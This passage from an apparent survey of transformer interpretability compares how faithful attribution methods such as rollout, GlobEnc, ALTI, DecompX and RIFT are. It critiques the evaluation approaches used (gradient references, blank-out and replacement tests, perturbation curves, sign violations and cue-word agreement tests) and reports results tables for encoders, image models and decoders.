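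Two years later, Modarressi and colleagues tested GlobEnc on the same film-review data with BERT-base, using the gradient multiplied by the embedding as the reference. Rollout scored −0.24. A method that used vector lengths and the measured residual connection scored 0.73. Adding the first normalisation lowered this to −0.21, while including both normalisations raised it to 0.77. The same pattern appeared in tests of whether one sentence follows from another (−0.05, 0.75, −0.06 and 0.78, in the same order) and of hate-speech detection (0.13, 0.66, 0.08 and 0.72). It also held for a larger BERT and for ELECTRA, another encoder. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few dimensions have extreme learned factors in the first normalisation and roughly opposite ones in the second, and they suspect that the two partly cancel.

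In 2023, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* used blank-out instead. It tested BERT-base on half of a set of 4,276 sentences that test grammatical agreement. In each sentence, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect word for a gap. Both this study and the 2022 one combined the layers by rollout, and the next table compares their results.

| Method | Gradient times embedding, film reviews | Blank-out, pre-trained BERT | Blank-out, fine-tuned BERT |
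|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based, 2020 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norm-based, with residual connection | 0.73 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norm-based, 2021 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | not tested | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | not tested | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Adding the residual connection to the 2020 norm-based score raised agreement by 0.29 in the first study but lowered it by 0.16 on the pre-trained model in the second. GlobEnc ranked first in one study and did no better than random scores in the other. Value Zeroing had the highest correlation with the blank-out order in the 2023 comparison, but that correlation was 0.31, which leaves most of the order unexplained.

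The two studies used different tasks, references and predicting positions, so the table can't show which of these differences caused the reversal. It does show that a high figure in one setting is weak evidence of a high figure in another.

### When the reference resembles the method

In both studies, the winning method was also very similar to the reference. Value Zeroing and blank-out each remove one token at a time and measure the change. GlobEnc's scores are vector lengths, and so was its reference:

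$$S_i = \left\| \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial e_i} \odot e_i \right\|_2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $y_c$ is the score of the correct class. If an embedding were twice as long and the gradient stayed the same, $S_i$ would double. GlobEnc computes its lengths from vectors that start as the same embeddings, so a token with a long embedding can rank high under both methods even if the model makes little use of it. Because $S_i$ is a length, it also ignores cancellation. If the products of gradient and embedding in two dimensions are 3 and −3, their sum, the usual estimate of the token's contribution to the class score, is 0, but the vector they form has length 4.2. GlobEnc's scores ignore cancellation in a similar way.

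In Modarressi and colleagues' tests on film reviews, attention weights combined with measured residual shares reached only 0.19, and replacing the weights with vector lengths raised this to 0.73. A more faithful score would produce such a jump, but so would a shared dependence on length. Length can't explain all of it, because the 2021 norm-based scores are also lengths and their result was −0.21. On hate speech, attention weights with measured residual shares already reached 0.53, and vector lengths added only 0.13. The shared dependence on length probably inflates agreement, but the size of the effect is unknown because none of the eight scores that Modarressi and colleagues compared was length alone.

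Im, Oldfield and colleagues included such a control in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), in a related experiment on two decoders, a Gemma 4 model and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They trained a small module that adds a vector at each position in a middle layer, so that the model responds as if someone had added a suggestion to the prompt or removed it. They scored these vectors with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input, then removed selected vectors one by one to measure their real effects. The median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Ranking the vectors by length alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, more than half of the agreement for each model.

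The choice of vectors also made agreement easier. In each text, the comparison used the five vectors with the largest scores and five random ones. If the top five all had larger effects than the random five, but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average 0.76. The medians of 0.58 and 0.68 therefore show that the method can distinguish large effects from small ones, but they show little about whether it can order the large ones.

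Rescaling the scores does not solve the length problem. The size of Integrated Gradients scores depends on the scale of the embeddings, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides each text's scores by the sum of their absolute values. This makes scores comparable across texts, but it doesn't change the order of tokens within a text, so any rank correlation computed from that order stays the same.

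A comparison of gradient-based methods suggests that similar formulas matter more than similar aims. Neely and colleagues tested two approximations of Shapley values, a way of dividing an outcome fairly among its contributors. One builds on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, which compares the activations with those for a reference input. On DistilBERT, each approximation agreed fairly well with the method it builds on, with rank correlations from 0.39 to 0.60 over five datasets. The two approximations have the same goal, but they agreed with each other at only 0.04 to 0.18. (These figures use Kendall's correlation, which counts pairs of tokens in the same and in opposite order, and tends to give smaller values than Spearman's.)

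### Is the reference itself faithful?

A gradient describes how the output would respond to a tiny change in an embedding, but replacing one word with another is a large change. Gradient attributions are therefore explanations that need testing too. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, a Shapley version of each, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for many masked versions of a text. Excluding pairs in which one method builds on the other, the average correlation between these five methods was 0.43 on a recurrent network but only 0.11 on DistilBERT. Attention rollout's average correlation with the five on DistilBERT was 0.17, slightly higher than the 0.11 among the methods themselves. If agreement were proof of faithfulness, at most one of the five could be close to the truth, and we would not know which.

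Neely and colleagues reject that conclusion. They argue that several different rankings may be equally faithful, because each captures only a narrow part of the model's behaviour, and they recommend that researchers stop using agreement as an evaluation. This recommendation applies well to agreement with gradients. As an alternative, they suggested in 2022 asking people whether an explanation matches their intuition, but that would measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

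Even if there is one true order, agreement with an imperfect reference guarantees little. Let $F$ be the flow scores, $R$ the reference and $T$ the true order. For any one sentence, their rank correlations must satisfy

$$\rho_{FT} \;\geq\; \rho_{FR}\,\rho_{RT} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{FR}^2)(1-\rho_{RT}^2)}$$

Suppose the flow scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the reference, the average for rollout on the verb-number task, and the reference has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth. The flow scores could then have no correlation with the truth at all. Even if the reference's correlation with the truth were 0.9, the flow scores' correlation with the truth could be as low as 0.33. These are worst cases, but the concern is with cases where the flow scores and the reference make the same mistakes.

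Blank-out is a better reference because it measures how much the probability falls when the unknown-word marker replaces the token. It is harder to infer from this drop what the token contributed to the original prediction. Blank-out gives low scores to words that duplicate one another, though tests that remove many tokens at once can reduce this problem. It also combines the value path with the attention-pattern effect. Most flow methods hold attention fixed, so they could describe the value path correctly and still disagree with blank-out.

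Ablation scores can also disagree with a faithful explanation because they have signs. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* subtracts the probability of the correct answer after blanking a token from the probability before, so a token that had pushed towards the wrong answer gets a negative score. In "the key to the cabinets", blanking "cabinets" may make "is" more likely. That would put "cabinets" at the bottom of the reference list, even though plenty of its content may have reached the gap where the verb is predicted. A flow method without signs would then get a lower agreement score for correctly reporting that content. The length of a gradient has no sign, so comparing an explanation with it can't reveal whether the explanation gets the direction of an effect wrong. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that faithfulness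 requires the right direction as well as the right importance, and that earlier tests of attention had checked only importance.

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) raised a different objection to Abnar and Zuidema's evaluation, that it included no benchmark that assigned relevance independently of the network under study. Chefer and colleagues' own test for text used passages that people had marked as leading to a decision. But a faithful explanation describes what this particular network computes, so the evidence for faithfulness has to come from the network and not from human labels. Their image experiments did rely on the network, as blank-out does, because they removed parts of the input and observed the network's response.

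A reference does need to be independent of the explanation method, so that agreement can't come from a shared formula. Chefer and colleagues' other complaint, that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention, is sound because raw attention is a weak baseline.

### Replacement tests on decoder language models

In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) applied a more careful version of the test to four decoders from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Most of the 576 prompts contained a list of records such as "river: M" and asked for one of the values. The others were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with a one-word answer. In each prompt, Jin and colleagues chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice, with different random tokens of the same kind (a letter with another letter, for example). The reference score was the average absolute change in the model's preference for the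 answer, so it measures how much a token matters but not whether it helps.

They used this reference to test a new flow score, RIFT, which starts from the same averaged matrices as attention rollout but uses only the best path from each token. A step with weight $w$ has resistance $1/w$, a path's resistance is the sum of its steps' resistances, and a token's score is one divided by the resistance of its lowest-resistance path. In the toy model with tokens a, b and c, the best path from a has weights 1 and 0.4, so its resistance is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 and a's score is 0.29. The scores for b and c are 0.09 and 0.25.

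RIFT's average correlation with the replacement effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across nine datasets. It beat rollout, attention flow and simple distance from the answer by 0.23 to 0.88. Jin and colleagues first expected a different score to work and found RIFT while exploring other prompts. They then finalized the code and the criterion for success before computing the reference scores for the new prompts, so it is unlikely that they just selected a score that happened to do well by chance.

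The older methods did badly because they mostly measured position. In 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest. Rollout also strongly favoured early tokens, as expected under a causal mask, which gives earlier tokens more routes to the final position. In a decoder with 28 layers, the token just before the final position has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. The test could expose this bias because the replacement effects in these prompts had almost no relation to position. In a dataset where the decisive words usually came first, the same bias would have made the methods agree with the replacement effects.

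The reference can also be unstable, since two random replacements of the same tokens correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT predicted the effects of one replacement 77 to 96 percent as well as the other replacement did, so its correlations may be close to the highest that such a noisy reference allows. The earlier encoder studies always inserted the same unknown-word marker, which makes the results repeatable but hides how much the ranking depends on the choice of marker.

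RIFT's success may not extend to tasks that combine information from many words. The tasks it was tested on all required the model to find something in its context and copy it. In 94 to 100 percent of prompts, the best route from the token holding the answer reached the final position in a single jump, which suits a score based on one path. Replacing an input word also can't confirm the path that RIFT returns. It shows only that the word mattered, and the effect could have travelled by another route.

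## What do perturbation curves measure?

Many evaluations remove tokens cumulatively, in the order an explanation ranks them, to catch words that duplicate each other, and record how the model's output changes. A steep fall is evidence that the prediction depends on the tokens the explanation ranked first. However, the curve also depends on how the researchers alter the text, and it favours methods that take the predicted class into account over methods that only estimate how much content moved.

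### From a curve to a score

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a model gives its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r_k$ be the $k$ percent of tokens that the explanation ranks highest. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in probability after removing these tokens. Sufficiency is the average fall after keeping only these tokens. Ferrando and colleagues used five levels, $B = \{0, 5, 10, 20, 50\}$, when they tested ALTI:

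$$\mathrm{Comp} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k \in B}\big(f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k \in B}\big(f(x) - f(r_k)\big)$$

A faithful explanation should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite its name, a low sufficiency score. A low sufficiency score means that little probability was lost when the model was given only the top-ranked tokens.

Suppose a model is 90 percent confident that a review is positive, and removing tokens has the following effect:

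| Share removed | Probability | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The falls sum to 1.00, and dividing by 6 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.167. The first row always adds zero, so even if the probability fell to zero in every other row, the score would be only 4 × 0.90 / 6 = 0.60. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* leaves out the 0 percent level and divides by four, so the same curve scores 0.25. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the formulas match. In this example, half of the total comes from the last row, where the text has lost half of its words and is least like what the model normally reads.

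Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims. In "The movie was great and amusing", an example from Modarressi and colleagues, either adjective alone is enough to make the sentence positive. An explanation that ranks "great" first and "amusing" last does well on sufficiency, because "great" supports the prediction by itself, but badly on comprehensiveness, because "amusing" still supports it after "great" is removed.

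The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the more general quantity, is the gap between the original output and the curve, averaged over the levels of removal and over all texts. Comprehensiveness is an AOPC for removing the most relevant tokens first, where a large area is good. Researchers also remove the least relevant tokens first, where a small area is good because removing unimportant words should change the prediction little. This second curve tests the same thing as sufficiency, since a text without its lowest-ranked 80 percent is its highest-ranked 20 percent.

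Some papers plot accuracy instead of probability. Accuracy changes only when the predicted class changes, so with two classes, a fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.60 has no effect on it.

### Results on text encoders, 2022 and 2023

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with earlier flow methods and several gradient attribution methods. The table gives some of their results for BERT on two datasets: SST-2, which contains single sentences from film reviews, and Yelp, which contains longer reviews of businesses.

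| Method | SST-2, comprehensiveness | SST-2, sufficiency | Yelp, comprehensiveness | Yelp, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.076 | 0.102 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.024 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.255 | 0.022 |

ALTI also came first on long film reviews, on a verb-number task, and on SST-2 with two other encoders, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Rollout had the lowest comprehensiveness in all these settings.

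The ranking in the middle of the table is less certain. On Yelp, GlobEnc is slightly ahead of Integrated Gradients by comprehensiveness but clearly behind it by sufficiency. The lead of 0.007 is also too small to rely on, because the paper gives two values for ALTI's comprehensiveness on Yelp that differ by about five times as much (0.255 in the main comparison and 0.221 in a later comparison of distance measures).

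Ferrando and colleagues changed one component at a time to find the source of ALTI's advantage. Scoring by the lengths of the vectors from the 2021 split of the attention block, with the layers combined by rollout, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.134 on SST-2. Scoring the same vectors by Euclidean distance from the block's output raised this to 0.300. Manhattan distance raised it only slightly further, to 0.317, and Euclidean distance was marginally better on the verb-number task. Adding the layer's second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, although GlobEnc's agreement with gradients had depended heavily on it.

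Most of the gain therefore came from taking direction into account, which comprehensiveness rewards. If a token worked against the prediction, removing it makes the model more confident and lowers the score, so a method does better if it ranks such tokens last. ALTI's zero scores only approximate this ranking, because ALTI doesn't use the predicted class.

In 2023, Modarressi and colleagues ran a similar test of DecompX on SST-2 and three other tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and detecting hate speech. They replaced tokens with BERT's mask token instead of deleting them. The table gives the AOPC for masking the most relevant tokens first.

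| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

The complete version of DecompX outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on SST-2, MNLI and hate speech, and by a smaller one on QNLI. It also performed best when the least relevant tokens were removed first. When only the 10 percent of tokens it ranked highest remained, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 2.64 points from 92.89 percent, compared with 7.34 points for the next best vector-based method and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

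ALTI outperformed Integrated Gradients in its own paper, but when Modarressi and colleagues compared the two, it fell behind on MNLI and QNLI, the two tasks with pairs of texts. The reason may be the task or the use of masking instead of deletion. It probably isn't how the two groups computed Integrated Gradients, because Modarressi and colleagues approximated the path more coarsely (with a step size of 0.1, compared with 100 steps in the ALTI paper), which should have put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage.

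The last row is the most informative for flow explanations. Without the classification head, DecompX has no scores for classes, so Modarressi and colleagues ranked tokens by the length of their vectors, which removed both the class and the sign from the explanation. On SST-2, the AOPC dropped from 0.627 to 0.288, below GlobEnc, even though the method still carried separate vectors through every layer. DecompX stayed ahead of all the other methods only on MNLI. On sentiment, the more detailed account of flow gave no advantage unless the scores also showed which class the tokens supported.

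The gradient methods in this comparison also gave unsigned scores, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced each gradient vector to its length. A signed version of Integrated Gradients would have been a fairer baseline for DecompX.

The accuracy figures also suggest that sign matters. On SST-2, masking DecompX's top tokens reduced accuracy to 40.8 percent, averaged over all levels of masking. If the two classes were equally common, a model that had only lost its evidence would be right about half the time. Accuracy below that level suggests that the remaining words often pushed the model towards the other class. For example, if a review contains both praise and complaints and the model classifies it as positive, a signed ranking removes the praise first and leaves the complaints.

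Modarressi and colleagues also tested Value Zeroing on RoBERTa, combining the layers by rollout. It performed poorly, although it had come first in the earlier comparison with blank-out scores. They attribute the conflict mainly to the earlier evaluation, because blanking out a single token can't detect interactions such as the one between "great" and "amusing". They concede that the set-ups also differed, since the earlier study used grammatical choices and theirs used classifiers trained on SST-2 and MNLI.

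The criticism of single-token blank-out is sound, but Value Zeroing's poor perturbation curves don't show that it misdescribes context mixing. The scores also depended on rollout, and they were unsigned and not specific to a class. DecompX, too, did badly on SST-2 when its scores lacked sign and class information.

### Images, and text combined with images

Rollout's poor results on text did not carry over to images. Chefer and colleagues tested it on a vision transformer, which treats small patches of an image as tokens. They masked between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels in each of 50,000 images and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. In the test they call positive perturbation, they masked the most relevant pixels first, so a small area is good. In negative perturbation, they masked the least relevant pixels first, so a large area is good.

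Rollout scored 20.05 on the positive test and 53.10 on the negative one. The last layer's attention weights scored 23.99 and 45.55. Chefer and colleagues' method, which combines LRP with the gradients of the attention weights, scored 17.03 and 54.16, so rollout was close. When they explained the true class instead of the predicted one, their method improved slightly, to 16.04 and 55.04. Rollout can't be targeted this way because its scores are the same for every class.

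Comparing the two curves shows whether a ranking contains any information. For rollout, the areas under the curves differ by 33 points. For an early version of LRP that counts only positive activations and weights, they differ by less than 2 points (41.94 and 43.49), so accuracy falls at almost the same rate whether removal starts from the top or the bottom of the ranking. This result is weak evidence about the later LRP rules for transformers, which treat attention and normalisation differently.

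Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, extended the test to two models that answer questions about images, LXMERT and VisualBERT. On 10,000 questions, they removed tokens from either the text or the image, leaving the other intact. When they removed text tokens from LXMERT, their new method and their earlier one gave similar curves, and rollout was among the methods that did much worse. When they removed image tokens, starting with those the new method rated least relevant, LXMERT's accuracy fell little even after more than 80 percent of them were removed.

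Accuracy in these tests never reached zero, even with all of one kind of input removed, because a model can answer some questions from the words alone. This minimum accuracy adds an amount to the area under the curve that does not depend on the explanation. The amount is the same for all methods tested on one model but may differ between models.

### Is the model missing evidence or reacting to a damaged text?

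Suppose a classifier labels "the film was not good" negative. Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "film" leaves "the was not good", which probably never appeared in the model's training data. The explanation is only about the evidence the model lost, but confidence can also fall because the deletion created new evidence or because the model handles broken sentences badly.

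The most serious objection to perturbation curves is that removing tokens produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Researchers have raised it repeatedly, for example Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. One reply is to choose a gentler form of removal. Modarressi and colleagues used the mask token because it appeared in BERT's pre-training. This helps when few tokens are masked, but BERT's pre-training hid only about 15 percent of the tokens in a text, and perturbation curves hide many more. Classifiers have also usually been fine-tuned on complete texts, without masks.

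Deleting a token introduces no strange symbols, but it shifts the position of every later word and can create phrases that weren't in the original text. Setting the attention weights on a token to zero keeps the other words in place but makes the model compute in a way it never did during training. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* uses all three forms of removal and averages the results. Averaging reduces the influence of any one form, but it also hides whether the form affects which explanation method scores best, so separate results for each form would be more useful.

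Removing tokens in random order partly tests whether the fall comes from the damage that removing any tokens would cause. In the same paper's tests on LXMERT and VisualBERT, random removal gave a comprehensiveness of 0.028, while the best method reached 0.318, so such general damage can't account for most of the fall. However, removing most tokens is harmless, and a method might still raise its score by selecting tokens whose absence especially confuses the model.

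Another response is to retrain the model, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test data and trains a new model on the result. The new model has been trained on inputs with features removed, but it is not the model that the explanation described. If the original classifier relied on "great", a new one trained without that word can learn to rely on "amusing". Accuracy would then stay high, and a faithful explanation of the original would appear unfaithful.

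Modarressi and colleagues included a retraining test of the opposite kind, which keeps the top-ranked tokens. They trained a new BERT model on only the top 20 percent of tokens in each SST-2 sentence. Its accuracy was 92.20 percent when DecompX selected the tokens, 88.30 with ALTI, 72.36 with GlobEnc and 64.56 with Integrated Gradients. GlobEnc therefore beat Integrated Gradients on this test, although Integrated Gradients had the better AOPC (0.340 against 0.307). One possible reason is that the new model can learn from the pattern of selection. If a method kept commas from positive reviews and full stops from negative ones, the new model could classify every review correctly, even if the punctuation had no effect on the original model's predictions.

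Unnatural inputs can also bias comparisons between types of explanation. Ferrando and colleagues report that Zaman and Belinkov found in 2022 that comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour perturbation-based explanations, and attributed this to the noise that unnatural inputs cause. For example, if a model reacts erratically to a missing comma, a method that deletes each token and measures the change will give the comma a high score. The evaluation then deletes the comma too and produces the same reaction, so the method scores well. The comma's score may correctly describe how the model handles damaged text, but it doesn't explain the prediction for the intact text.

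This bias can't explain why ALTI and DecompX beat their competitors, because neither paper compared its method with standard perturbation methods such as LIME. Modarressi and colleagues left these out because earlier work had found them slow and unreliable. But if a flow method lost to a perturbation method on such a curve, the bias would make that result weak evidence against the flow method.

### Comparing scores between models

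ALTI's comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 0.317 for BERT, 0.269 for RoBERTa and 0.332 for DistilBERT. A model that relies a little on each of many words will lose confidence slowly whatever order they are removed in, so DistilBERT's higher score doesn't show that ALTI explains it most faithfully.

One remedy is to rescale each score by what was possible. Let $A$ be the AOPC of an explanation for one text, and let $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could produce for that text and model:

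$$A_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

Suppose that AOPC can range from 0.05 to 0.25 on one model and from 0.10 to 0.70 on another. An explanation with an AOPC of 0.20 on the first model has a normalised score of 0.75. An explanation with an AOPC of 0.40 on the second model has a normalised score of only 0.50, although its raw score is twice as high.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that Edin and colleagues (2025) normalise AOPC to compare models and texts. This kind of rescaling requires the lowest and highest possible scores for each text, which are hard to find. A text of 10 tokens has 3.6 million possible orders in which to perturb its tokens, so longer texts require an approximate search. Rescaling can't change which of two explanations scores better on a particular text, but it can change which scores better on average,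 because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores.

Normalisation also doesn't correct for the effects of unnatural inputs. The perturbation order with the highest AOPC may be the one that confuses the model most, in which case a faithful explanation would rightly score lower.

### Errors of sign

Comprehensiveness partly accounts for sign, because removing a token that opposed the prediction makes the fall negative, but this effect is easy to miss in an average. Suppose that in the earlier example, removing the top 5 percent of tokens had raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.95 instead of lowering it to 0.85, with the later values unchanged. The falls would add up to 0.90, and the score would be 0.150 instead of 0.167. This is only a tenth lower, even though the explanation's most prominent claim would be wrong.

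The faithfulness violation test looks at this claim directly. It takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, $w(x^*)$, and measures the change in the model's confidence after removing it:

$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*), \qquad \text{violation if } w(x^*)\,\Delta C < 0$$

A positive score should correspond to a fall in confidence, and a negative score to a rise. The table gives average results for LXMERT and VisualBERT. GenAtt is the method Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2021.

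| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.028 | 0.189 | 46.8% |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.136 | 0.150 | 45.4% |
| Attention rollout | 0.073 | 0.190 | 43.4% |
| Norm-based (2020), last layer | 0.146 | 0.146 | 42.3% |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.090 | 0.159 | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.120 | 0.139 | 41.9% |
| GenAtt | 0.318 | 0.093 | 21.2% |

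Rollout barely improved on random scores in any column, and it was worse than the last layer's attention weights on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It had easily beaten those weights on the vision transformer. One difference is that LXMERT has separate attention steps between text and image, which rollout's original definition does not cover.

To check whether existing measures would reveal sign errors, the researchers sampled equal numbers of LXMERT's predictions at different levels of violation. The distributions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency were almost the same at every level. The researchers suggest that, as in the example above, errors in the top-ranked token are hidden because these measures also remove many other tokens.

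They attribute the high violation rates of attention weights and norm-based scores to these scores never being negative, but this is only part of the explanation. GenAtt multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and discards the negative products, so its scores are never negative either. It still had the fewest violations, because a token that supports the predicted class is more likely to end up at the top of its ranking. Gradient times embedding can give negative scores, but it did slightly worse than random.

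An experiment on simpler, non-transformer models supports the same conclusion. On Yelp reviews, the top attention weight had the wrong sign in 31 percent of cases. Multiplying the weights by their gradients reduced this to 2 percent. Multiplying by only the sign of the gradient reduced it to 16 percent, and multiplying by only its absolute size reduced it to 15 percent. The size of the gradient was as useful as its sign, even though it can't make any score negative.

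The test examines only one token per text, and because it relies on removal, it also has the problem of unnatural inputs. It is unfair to rollout if the reader takes rollout's scores literally, as estimates of content rather than support. The 43.4 percent violation rate is strong evidence against reading a high rollout score as support for the prediction, but it is not evidence that rollout traced the content wrongly.

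### Long prompts and decoder language models

These results come from encoders and image models tested between 2020 and 2023, so the rankings in the tables don't show which method works best on a current decoder language model.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from July 2026, still describes comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the common way to test highlighted words for faithfulness. It treats them as narrow diagnostic tests to be used with others, because removing words can also remove useful context and captures only one kind of dependence. One of its studies found that highlighted tokens did not necessarily show how a model used its context, even when they scored well on faithfulness.

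Applying the curves to decoders requires new choices. Most decoders have no mask token, so researchers must delete tokens or replace them with others. The random replacements of the same kind that Jin and colleagues used for single tokens would be a reasonable starting point. Prompts also contain both instructions and evidence, and a test of evidence should leave the question in place. Removing the question will change the answer, but it doesn't show which sentence in an attached document the model relied on.

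The usual percentages are too coarse for long prompts. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the first 5 percent is 500 tokens, which may be more than the relevant evidence. Two explanations could then have the same comprehensiveness even if one ranked the decisive sentence first and the other ranked it behind 400 irrelevant tokens. Removing 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 tokens would distinguish them.

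## What do tests with known relevant words show?

If researchers know which word decides the answer, they can check where an explanation ranks it without removing anything from the text. These tests are good at exposing methods that overlook a decisive word. A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the task determines which word a competent reader needs, but the model may also use other words.

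### How a cue-word test works

Researchers first confirm that the model usually gets the answer right, then look at the score the explanation gives to the cue word, which determines the answer. If the model has to choose the verb that follows "the key to the cabinets", the cue word is "key". "Cabinets" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that could lead the model to choose the wrong verb form.

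Suppose a method gives the five words scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The cue word's share of the total is 0.3. It ranks second, so its reciprocal rank (one divided by its rank) is 0.5. That is barely better than chance, since random scoring would give an average reciprocal rank of 0.46 in a text of five tokens. In a text of 30 tokens, the average would be only 0.13, so results from texts of different lengths are not directly comparable.

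*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* applied this test to Value Zeroing, using the same 4,276 agreement sentences as in its blank-out comparison. The sentences came from five sets in BLiMP, a collection of pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The missing word was a verb, a pronoun ("themselves" or "herself") or a determiner ("these" or "this"). BERT chose the right word 96 percent of the time before fine-tuning on half of the sentences and 99 percent afterwards. For each layer, the study measured the cue word's share of the scores at the gap and the average precision, which equals the reciprocal rank when there is only one cue word.

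Raw attention weights did worse than random scores, probably because much of the attention goes to special tokens and other uninformative positions. The 2020 norm-based method did much better, but its 2021 extension gave the cue words little weight. Value Zeroing gave the cue words more weight across the layers than the other flow methods did. Gradient methods highlighted these words only in the early layers.

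The result for raw attention is convincing, but the comparison between the other methods is less so because they measure different things. The 2021 method also counts what a position keeps through the residual connection, which is usually most of its content, so the cue word would get only a small share even if the scores were accurate. Value Zeroing measures only the effect of removing value vectors.

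Grammar also doesn't specify the layer in which the model should use "key". By layer 8, the gap's vector may already encode the singular number, in which case a faithful method would give the "key" position a low score in that layer. The researchers instead expected the gap's vector to encode number better in layers where the cue word scores higher, and checked this with a separate probing test.

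### Decomposition methods on six language models

Arras and colleagues built a larger agreement test in 2025, using Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb. They used a grammar parser to identify each verb's subject and discarded unsuitable cases, such as verbs with identical singular and plural forms. About 28,500 sentences remained for each family of models. BERT read whole sentences with the verb hidden, whereas GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 read only the text before the verb. The models chose the right verb form in 92 to 97 percent of cases, and the comparison used only these correct cases.

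Each method explained the difference between the logits of the predicted verb form and the opposite form. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the subject, where 1 means the method always ranked the subject first. "Gradient" is the size of the gradient vector, without a sign.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
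| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit performed best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP performed best on Llama. The simple gradient slightly outperformed AttnLRP on BERT-base but did about as well as random scores on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differed so much between model families with similar components.

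One possible factor is the special token that marks the start of a text for Llama. In the paper's examples, ALTI-Logit gave high importance to both this token and the subject. If it ranks the start token first and the subject second, it scores only 0.5. That ranking isn't necessarily wrong, because a model may be generally biased toward plural verbs, and part of that bias could come from the start token.

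The results on BERT are generally lower because its inputs averaged 30 tokens, compared with 11 for the decoders. Arras and colleagues attribute this difference in length to how each model splits words into tokens, but much of it must come from cutting off the decoders' text before the verb.

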